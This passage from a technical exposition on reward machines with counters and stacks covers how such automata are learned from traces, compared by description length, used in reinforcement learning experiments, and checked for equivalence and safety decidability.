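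4. The colours become control states of the one-counter automaton, and the position in a row gives the counter value. If the algorithm needs more than n³ colours, it chose the wrong repetition and tries another.

There are only polynomially many repetitions to try, and at least one works once n is large enough. The total time is polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton. The learned automaton may have more states than the smallest one, but only polynomially more, so the polynomial running time doesn't contradict the hardness of finding a smallest automaton.

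The polynomials are far too large for practical use. The formulas in Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith's proof imply that for n = 4, the DFA in step 1 must be correct on all strings up to a length of at least 7 × 10³⁷ labels. For the counting task, such a DFA would have about that many states. OL\* needs no counter values, but it must first build the kind of huge DFA that the counter was meant to avoid.

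### Turning the growth into a grammar

Yellin and Weiss also learn from the growth of the DFA, but they need only the first few automata that L\* proposes. They compare each DFA with the next, extract what L\* added, and look for additions that recur. The recurring additions become the rules of a context-free grammar, which can describe languages that need a stack as well as those that need a counter.

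Take the language of balanced round and square brackets. Suppose one DFA accepts (), ()() and so on. Reading ( moves it from its start state to a second state, and reading ) moves it back. The next DFA also accepts ([]) because it has a third state. Reading [ moves it from the second state to the third, and reading ] moves it back.

The algorithm reads both DFAs in parallel from their start states and finds the states they have in common. The rest of the larger DFA is a loop consisting of [ and ]. Since L\* attached this loop between ( and ), the algorithm records the rule that a pair of square brackets may appear inside a pair of round ones. The full language has six rules of this kind, two for the pairs that may appear at the start and four for the ways one pair may appear inside another.

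Each rule then becomes one or more rules of a grammar. The grammar replaces a symbol between ( and ) with any sequence of permitted pairs, each of which can contain further pairs. It therefore covers brackets at every depth, although each DFA in the sequence handles only a few levels. The automatic conversion produces 12 rules, while the shortest grammar for the language has four.

For a small network trained on this language, L\* produced 24 DFAs. It added each of the two loops 11 times, and the resulting grammar was correct. The network may still make mistakes on deeply nested strings, but these don't affect the grammar if L\* finds enough correct additions before it starts to learn the mistakes.

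Yellin and Weiss ignore any addition that occurs only once. Without a threshold, the results were much worse, and higher thresholds often removed correct rules. In the grammar for three types of bracket, one wrong addition was included because it occurred twice, and some correct rules were missing because L\* hadn't added those combinations often enough. They counted that grammar as partly correct and four of the other 14 as incorrect.

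Three of the incorrect grammars were for languages that allow alternatives, such as either ab or cd in the same place. L\* sometimes added one alternative several steps before the other, and the algorithm couldn't combine the two additions into one rule. In one of these runs, a single long counterexample added almost 30 states, and the algorithm couldn't infer anything useful from them.

The counting task doesn't fit this format, because each rule inserts a piece into an accepted string, so removing that piece must leave an accepted string. In aabb, for example, removing the middle ab leaves ab, which is in the same language. No piece of aabcc can be removed like this. Removing a piece that contains the b loses a necessary label, and removing any other piece leaves unequal numbers of a's and c's. Yellin and Weiss note that the format also excludes marked palindromes, which consist of a word,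 a marker and the word reversed. A person who sees L\* add the same two states for each count could still write the task's two-rule grammar by hand.

### What an agent can supply

The teachers in these experiments were automata, programs and networks, but an agent sees only labels and rewards and has to produce each string by acting in its environment.

Counter values are the hardest to supply, because the counter is part of the machine that the learner is trying to find. Sometimes a sensor measures the same quantity, such as the number of parcels on board the delivery robot's van, and its reading can serve as the counter value. But a designer who knows that this number determines the reward already knows much of what the learner is supposed to find.

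If each label has a fixed effect on the counter, the learner could run Neider and Löding's method for every combination of effects and keep the smallest result. This is practical for three labels, which have only 27 combinations, but ten labels have 59,049.

A SAT solver could also choose the counter changes. JIRP's formula could include a variable for the change on each transition, and these changes would determine the counter values along each stored trace. The first half of JIRP's convergence proof would then apply to the counting task. The three-state counter machine fits every sample, so the smallest consistent machine would never have more than three states, however high the episode limit. The hypothesis would therefore eventually stop changing. With short episodes, it could still be wrong on longer sequences.

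Shortest counterexamples are also hard to get, since the agent finds counterexamples in whatever order its policy produces them. Mathew and colleagues point out that a learner can instead ask whether its hypothesis is right on all strings up to a given length, and polynomially many such questions are enough. A teacher with an automaton can answer them efficiently, but an agent would have to produce every string up to that length, and the number of strings grows exponentially with the length.

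A limit on the number of states makes the question finite again. Mathew and colleagues prove that two real-time one-counter automata with at most K states are equivalent if they agree on acceptance and counter values for all strings of up to 2K⁵ labels. For K = 4, that length is 2,048. No such length exists for the counting task if the learner can propose only DFAs. Using this result, however, requires knowing that some one-counter automaton with at most four states is correct.

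### Choosing by length of description

A learner that is allowed to use counters won't necessarily use them. A finite machine, such as the cut-off machine, can still fit the traces up to any given horizon, so the learner needs a criterion that favors the counter machine. One option is to favor the machine with the shorter description, which is the counter machine.

Suppose a learner writes each machine as a full transition table. For a finite reward machine, the table has one entry for every combination of state and label, and each entry gives the next state and one bit for the reward. A machine with eight states and three labels has 24 entries. Each entry takes three bits for the next state and one for the reward, so the table takes 96 bits.

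The counter machine has three states and separate entries for a zero and a positive counter, which makes 18 entries. Each entry needs two bits for the next state and one for the reward. The counter change takes one more bit when the counter is zero and two when it is positive. The nine entries for a zero counter take 36 bits and the other nine take 45, for a total of 81 bits.

| Largest N within the horizon (m) | States in the finite machine | Bits for the finite machine | Bits for the counter machine |
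|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 81 |
| 3 | 8 | 96 | 81 |
| 50 | 102 | 2,448 | 81 |

The comparison assumes that the traces determine the reward of every sequence within the horizon. Both machines then reproduce the data exactly, so neither needs extra bits to encode exceptions. A learner that selects the shorter description returns the finite machine at m = 2 and the counter machine from m = 3 onwards.

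The exact switching point depends on the code. If the learner lists only the transitions that keep the task alive or give a reward, the counter machine takes 60 bits and is already shorter at m = 2, where the finite machine takes 63. At m = 50, the counter machine is shorter by more than 2,000 bits under either code.

For marked palindromes over two symbols, the difference appears early and grows much faster. When the words have up to three symbols, the finite reward machine has 30 states and takes 540 bits as a full table. A machine with a stack needs only four states for the same task. Its table has separate entries for an empty stack and for each of the two symbols that can be on top, and each entry includes two bits to choose between pushing either symbol, removing one and doing nothing. The full table takes 180 bits for words of any length.

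A preference for short descriptions can also lead to a wrong machine. If the designer of the counting task gives no reward when N is above 1,000, the traces up to N = 50 are the same as for the unlimited task, so the learner returns the three-state counter machine in both cases. In the capped task, this machine is right until the agent completes a sequence with more than 1,000 a's, for which it wrongly predicts a reward.

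## Reward machines with counters and stacks: what they save and what still grows

Researchers who build reward machines with counters or stacks have mostly not studied how to learn the machines. In the experiments below, the agent receives a finished machine and learns only how to act. The machine stays the same size however long the episodes get, but the policy usually grows, because the agent plans over the machine's counts or stack contents as well as its states.

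### A counting machine with two working states

Bester and colleagues' counting reward automaton extends the one-counter automaton of the previous section to k counters and outputs a reward on each move. A move can change each counter by any fixed whole number, and the machine may also move without reading a label.

For the counting task, Bester and colleagues draw a machine with one counter, two working states and an end state:

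| State | Label | Counter | Next state | Change to counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | a | any | u0 | +1 | 0 |
| u0 | b | positive | u1 | 0 | 0 |
| u0 | neither a nor b | any | u0 | 0 | 0 |
| u1 | c | positive | u1 | −1 | 0 |
| u1 | b | positive | u1 | 0 | 0 |
| u1 | any or none | zero | end | 0 | 1 |

On aabcc it runs as follows:

| Label read | State | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
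| (start) | u0 | 0 | |
| a | u0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | u0 | 2 | 0 |
| b | u1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | u1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | u1 | 0 | 0 |
| none | end | 0 | 1 |

Because the last move needs no label, the reward can arrive with the second c. The same three states work for every N ≥ 1. To reward a lone b as well, the designer has to add a transition for b when the counter is zero.

The drawn machine also rewards some sequences that the task doesn't allow. It ignores a c before the b, and it ignores a second b, so it rewards acbc and abbc. An agent in LetterEnv can produce acbc, since the C cell is there from the start. A reader can find this mistake in a table with six rows and fix it by sending the wrong labels to the end state without a reward. In a finite machine with 102 states, the equivalent mistake would be spread over dozens of transitions.

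### What the counting experiments compared

Bester and colleagues tested a slightly longer task in LetterEnv, a^N b c d^N. They compared the counting automaton with CRM, the reward machine algorithm from Toro Icarte's group, run with and without extra rewards for progress. The counting automaton handled every N with one machine and one policy, whereas CRM used a separate reward machine for each N. Across 40 trials, the counting automaton needed fewer environment steps than CRM.

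Both sides used counterfactual updates. The label from an environment step doesn't depend on the machine's configuration, so the learner can compute the next configuration and reward for every possible count and update all the corresponding action values. Bester and colleagues prove that, when episodes are capped, one large finite machine that imitates the counter yields the same information from each step. The advantage in LetterEnv therefore seems to come from training one machine for all N instead of several, and the counter makes that one machine easy to write.

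In their other task, an agent in an office grid must collect a random amount of mail, make exactly one coffee for each item and deliver everything. It fails if it breaks a decoration or makes the wrong number of coffees. The counting automaton needs two counters, one for mail and one for coffee, but only three working states. A reward machine needs a state for each combination of working state and counter values, and Bester and colleagues had to write a program to generate it. Over five trials, the agent again learned faster with the counting automaton.

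They also asked ChatGPT to write a machine from an English description. The task was to collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration. ChatGPT produced a correct finite automaton, and an agent using it learned about as fast as one using an ordinary reward machine. This task is regular and leaves the counters unused, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model can write a machine that counts.

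### Stacks and written specifications

In a pushdown reward machine, each transition depends on the state, the label and the top symbol of a stack. The transition replaces that symbol with a string of symbols, which may be empty. Varricchione and colleagues use four states for the maze task, in which the agent must reach a treasure and then retrace its route. The machine pushes each outward move onto the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the one on top of the stack, which the machine then removes. A wrong move earns −1 and ends the task, while the correct move back to the starting point earns 1.

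A counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol above a bottom marker. Varricchione and colleagues use this to translate any counting automaton with one counter into a pushdown machine. To add 3 to the counter, the machine pushes three symbols. To subtract 3, it passes through extra states that remove one symbol each. The count is zero when the marker is on top. An automaton with two counters has no such translation in general, because two counters are strictly more powerful than one stack.

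Donnelly and colleagues have the designer write a text specification instead of drawing a diagram. They use the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes permitted sequences of events and lets definitions take numbers as parameters. The specification for N a's followed by N b's takes three lines. One definition raises a number n with each a, and another lowers it with each b until it reaches zero. A program called a monitor reads the events, tracks which part of the specification remains to be fulfilled, and passes this to the agent.

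In one experiment, the A cell displayed a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to observe B, C and N repetitions of D. The RML agent learned the task for every N. The counting automata failed for N above 3 because they treat each displayed number as a separate label, and the researchers had defined labels only up to 3, a limit they describe as arbitrary. For N up to 3, a counting automaton with counterfactual updates learned faster than the RML agent, and one without them learned more slowly. These speeds are only roughly comparable because the agents received different bonuses for progress.

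Donnelly and colleagues also claim that RML specifications stay short where other machines grow. In their example, the agent observes A N times and then B, and must then go to C if N is below a constant M, or to D otherwise. They count a constant number of branches for RML and M branches for both reward machines and counting automata.

This is too pessimistic for counting automata, which can use the same number of states for every M because they can add any constant in one move. The machine adds M − 1 on the first a and subtracts 1 on each further a while the counter is positive. If the counter is positive at b, N was below M.

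| Formalism | Memory | What the designer writes | Who wrote the machines in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting reward automaton | k counters | States, transitions, counter changes | The researchers, and ChatGPT for one regular task |
| Pushdown reward machine | One stack | States, transitions, stack changes | The researchers |
| RML reward machine | Stored values | A text specification | The researchers |

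No agent learned any of these machines from traces. Varricchione and colleagues list the automatic construction of pushdown machines as future work.

### The count moves into the policy

When a reward machine has a counter or a stack, the agent plans over pairs of environment state and machine configuration, because the machine state alone doesn't determine future rewards.

Donnelly and colleagues compared their agent with one trained in RMLGym, an earlier framework that gives the agent the monitor's rewards but hides the monitor's state. Even with N fixed at 1, the RMLGym agent did not learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes. When it is next to C, it can't tell whether it has already observed B, and the same step leads to progress in one case and failure in the other.

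Bester and colleagues keep the number of configurations finite by limiting episodes to H steps. No counter can then exceed Γ, which is H times the largest amount the machine can add in one move. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has |U| states, including end states, the product has at most

|S| × |U| × (Γ + 1)^k

states. Without the limit on episodes, there is no bound.

For the counting task, this formula gives 3 × (H + 1) configurations. Many of them are useless. For example, a machine that has counted 80 a's can't reach the reward in an episode of 101 labels. The fourth column of the table leaves these out. The table is for the strict version of the machine, extended to reward a lone b.

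| Longest episode, in labels | States in the smallest finite machine | States in the counting automaton | Configurations that can still lead to the reward, plus the end state | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 101 | 102 | 3 | 102 | 306 |
| 1,001 | 1,002 | 3 | 1,002 | 3,006 |

The second and fourth columns agree because two histories that lead to the same configuration receive the same rewards from then on, so the configurations reachable within the horizon could serve as the states of a finite machine. Any correct machine, whatever its memory, must therefore be able to reach at least as many configurations as the smallest finite machine has states. In the 108-cell grid, an agent that distinguishes all 102 configurations has 108 × 102 = 11,016 situations to learn about, whichever machine it uses.

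The machine's correctness at higher counts doesn't carry over to such a policy. Suppose an agent has trained with N up to 50. The counting automaton rewards a^51 b c^51 correctly, but the agent's table has no learned values for a count of 51. Counterfactual updates could fill in these values if the learner ran them for counts it has never reached, but Bester and colleagues suggest saving time by running them only for counts that have already occurred.

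A neural network could take the count as a numerical input and might extend its behaviour to larger counts. Donnelly and colleagues recommend this encoding for learners that approximate values, but note that it has no convergence guarantee when the monitor has infinitely many states. Their experiments used only finitely many states.

Stacks can make the growth exponential. Let G be the number of stack symbols and n the number of labels in an episode. If the machine pushes at most p symbols per move and makes at most e pushing moves in a row without reading a label, the stack never holds more than n × p × (e + 1) symbols. Varricchione and colleagues count the possible stack contents up to this length. With one symbol, the number grows linearly with the episode. With two or more, a policy that sees the whole stack can grow as fast as

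G^(n × p × (e + 1)).

Replacing the stack with counters doesn't avoid this. For marked palindromes, they show that any counting automaton also needs exponentially many configurations.

### Policies that see only the top of the stack

Varricchione and colleagues also train policies that see the environment state, the machine state and only the top k stack symbols. The size of such a policy grows by a factor on the order of G^k for two or more symbols, however long the episodes are. In the maze, which has four symbols and one push per move, the numbers of possible stack views are:

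| Longest episode, in moves | Whole stack | Top two symbols | Top symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,365 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | 21 | 5 |
| 20 | about 1.5 trillion | 21 | 5 |

In the maze, the agent needs only the top stack symbol to choose its next move. On the way out, it should take the shortest route to the treasure, whatever is on the stack. On the way back, it should do the opposite of the move on top. The symbols below matter later, but each will be on top by the time the agent needs it.

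Seeing only the top of the stack is also enough for the counting task. The agent visits A until the cell changes to B, then visits B, then keeps returning to C while any c is still due, without needing to know how many. With two working states and two possible top symbols, the policy in the 108-cell grid covers at most 432 situations for every N. A designer could get the same saving with a finite machine by showing the agent only whether any c's are due, but the top of the stack provides this grouping automatically.

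In other tasks, the best action now depends on the hidden symbols. If the stack lists rooms to clean and each room needs different supplies, the agent should collect everything in one trip to the storage room, so it has to see the whole list. Varricchione and colleagues show this in PaintWorld, where the stack holds one to five paint stains and a request for i units of soap incurs a penalty of i/(i + 1). The penalty is 0.83 for one request for five units, but totals 2.5 for five requests for one unit each. They trained five agents, each seeing a different number of symbols from one to five. Each additional symbol improved the policy, and only the agent that saw all five was optimal.

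Varricchione and colleagues give a test for when a policy needs to see only the top k stack symbols. The user computes the optimal values on the full product and groups situations that share the environment state, machine state and top k symbols. If the situations in each group have the same value and the same best actions, a policy that sees only the top k symbols can be as good as one that sees the whole stack.

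The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the maze, two situations can share a position and a top symbol but have different numbers of moves left to retrace. Discounting gives them different values, even though the best move is the same. One action that is optimal for every situation in the group is enough, because a policy that always takes an optimal action is optimal.

The test also takes a lot of computation. The full product is infinite, so the user has to limit the stack to what fits in an episode, and the limited product can still be exponentially large. A short argument about the task, like the one for the maze, avoids this computation and covers every length.

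Seeing only the top of the stack mattered most in the maze experiments. Varricchione and colleagues used grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. The only agent to solve all three saw just the top symbol and used plain Q-learning. The agents that saw the whole stack solved only the smallest. The top-symbol agent also solved only the smallest when it used counterfactual updates, because updating for every observed stack used up the time allowed per episode.

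The counting automaton had to store the route as a number in base 4. Recording the move at step i means adding up to 3 × 4^i, which is about 3.1 million at step 10, but the automaton can add only a small constant at a time. An agent with this machine solved the smallest maze with plain Q-learning but solved no mazes with counterfactual updates. In LetterEnv, where one count is enough, the better pushdown agents and the better counting agent performed about equally well.

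Another experiment trained agents in a 20-by-20 grid on episodes with four deliveries, then tested them on episodes with eight. Those that saw one or two stack symbols learned to make all eight consistently, provided they used counterfactual updates or split the task into subtasks. A table with one entry per count can't generalise this way. However, Varricchione and colleagues note that among their plain Q-learning agents, only the one that sees the whole stack is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in the limit.

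They also tested a continuous environment in which the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then reproduce their parities in reverse order. On the larger map, the agent with the pushdown machine learned the task, but a recurrent network without the machine didn't. The comparison shows how much a correct machine helps, though the network had to learn for itself the memory rule that the researchers had written into the machine.

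### What remains decidable

A designer with two versions of a machine may want to know whether they always give the same rewards. For finite machines, Moore's result makes this easy to check. Valiant and Paterson proved in 1975 that equivalence is also decidable for deterministic one-counter automata, and Sénizergues proved it for deterministic pushdown automata in 1997, about three decades after the question was posed. The known algorithms for the pushdown case have enormous worst-case running times.

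These results concern acceptance, but they extend to machines with finitely many reward values if each value is checked separately. For example, comparing the drawn counting machine with the strict version would return a sequence on which they differ, such as acbc. The check can also ignore sequences that the environment can't produce, because the attainable sequences of a finite environment form a regular language, which a pushdown automaton can track in its states.

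Safety questions about a finite environment and a machine with one stack are easier than equivalence questions. An algorithm can work with the top stack symbol and the pairs of environment and machine states, which form a finite set of control states. It doesn't need to visit the product's configurations one by one, a search that might never finish because there are infinitely many of them.

It builds a table of triples (p, z, q), each meaning that the system can start in control state p with z on top of the stack, remove z, and end in control state q.

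1. If a move from p removes z and leads to q, add (p, z, q).
2. If a move from p leads to r and replaces z with y on top of x, look for triples (r, y, t) and (t, x, q). If both are in the table, add (p, z, q).
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

Longer pushes work the same way, with one triple per symbol. The counting task in the 108-cell grid has 324 control states and two stack symbols, so the table has at most 209,952 entries. A further search then finds all reachable combinations of control state and top symbol, for stacks of every height. It uses the triples to skip over everything that happens above a given symbol.

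The algorithm can therefore decide whether the agent can ever enter a given room while the machine is in a given state, or whether the machine can give a reward while deliveries are still on the stack. It can also check any rule that a finite automaton can express, such as never entering the workshop after departure, because the engineer can combine the automaton's states with the control states. To check one policy instead of all behaviour, the engineer can include the policy in the model if it uses only the top k stack symbols. A policy that depends on the whole stack doesn't generally fit into finitely many control states.

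This method would also have exposed the false proof of delivery in the looping machine, without limiting the number of parcels. The looping machine is finite, so the environment model can use the single counter to track the parcels on board. The search then finds that the machine can give the reward while a parcel is still in the van.

If the reward machine also has its own counter, the model has two counters. This is harmless if the two counts always differ by a bounded amount, because the model can store one count and the difference. In general, though, no algorithm is guaranteed to give an answer for a model with two counters.

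Varricchione and colleagues note, citing Minsky, that a machine with two counters can simulate a Turing machine. A designer could therefore write a counting reward automaton that simulates one step of a program at each label and gives a reward only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether the agent can ever receive that reward or whether the automaton is equivalent to one that never gives a reward, because deciding either would solve the halting problem.

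| Memory | Are two machines equivalent? | Can the agent reach an unsafe situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Decidable | Decidable |
| One counter | Decidable | Decidable |
| One stack | Decidable, but very hard in general | Decidable |
| Two or more counters | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The office task with mail and coffee falls in the last row. Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every such machine, so an engineer may still be able to prove that the task's three-state machine is correct, for example by showing that every move preserves the right relation between the two counters. Capping episode length makes all the questions decidable again, but the answers hold only up to the cap. With a cap of 100 steps, the search may have to cover 101², or 10,201, pairs of counter values for each combination of cell and machine state.

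Donnelly and colleagues describe decidability as an open question for RML. Their example specifications already add to a stored number, subtract from it and compare it with zero. If a specification can do this with two independent numbers, the halting argument applies to it too.
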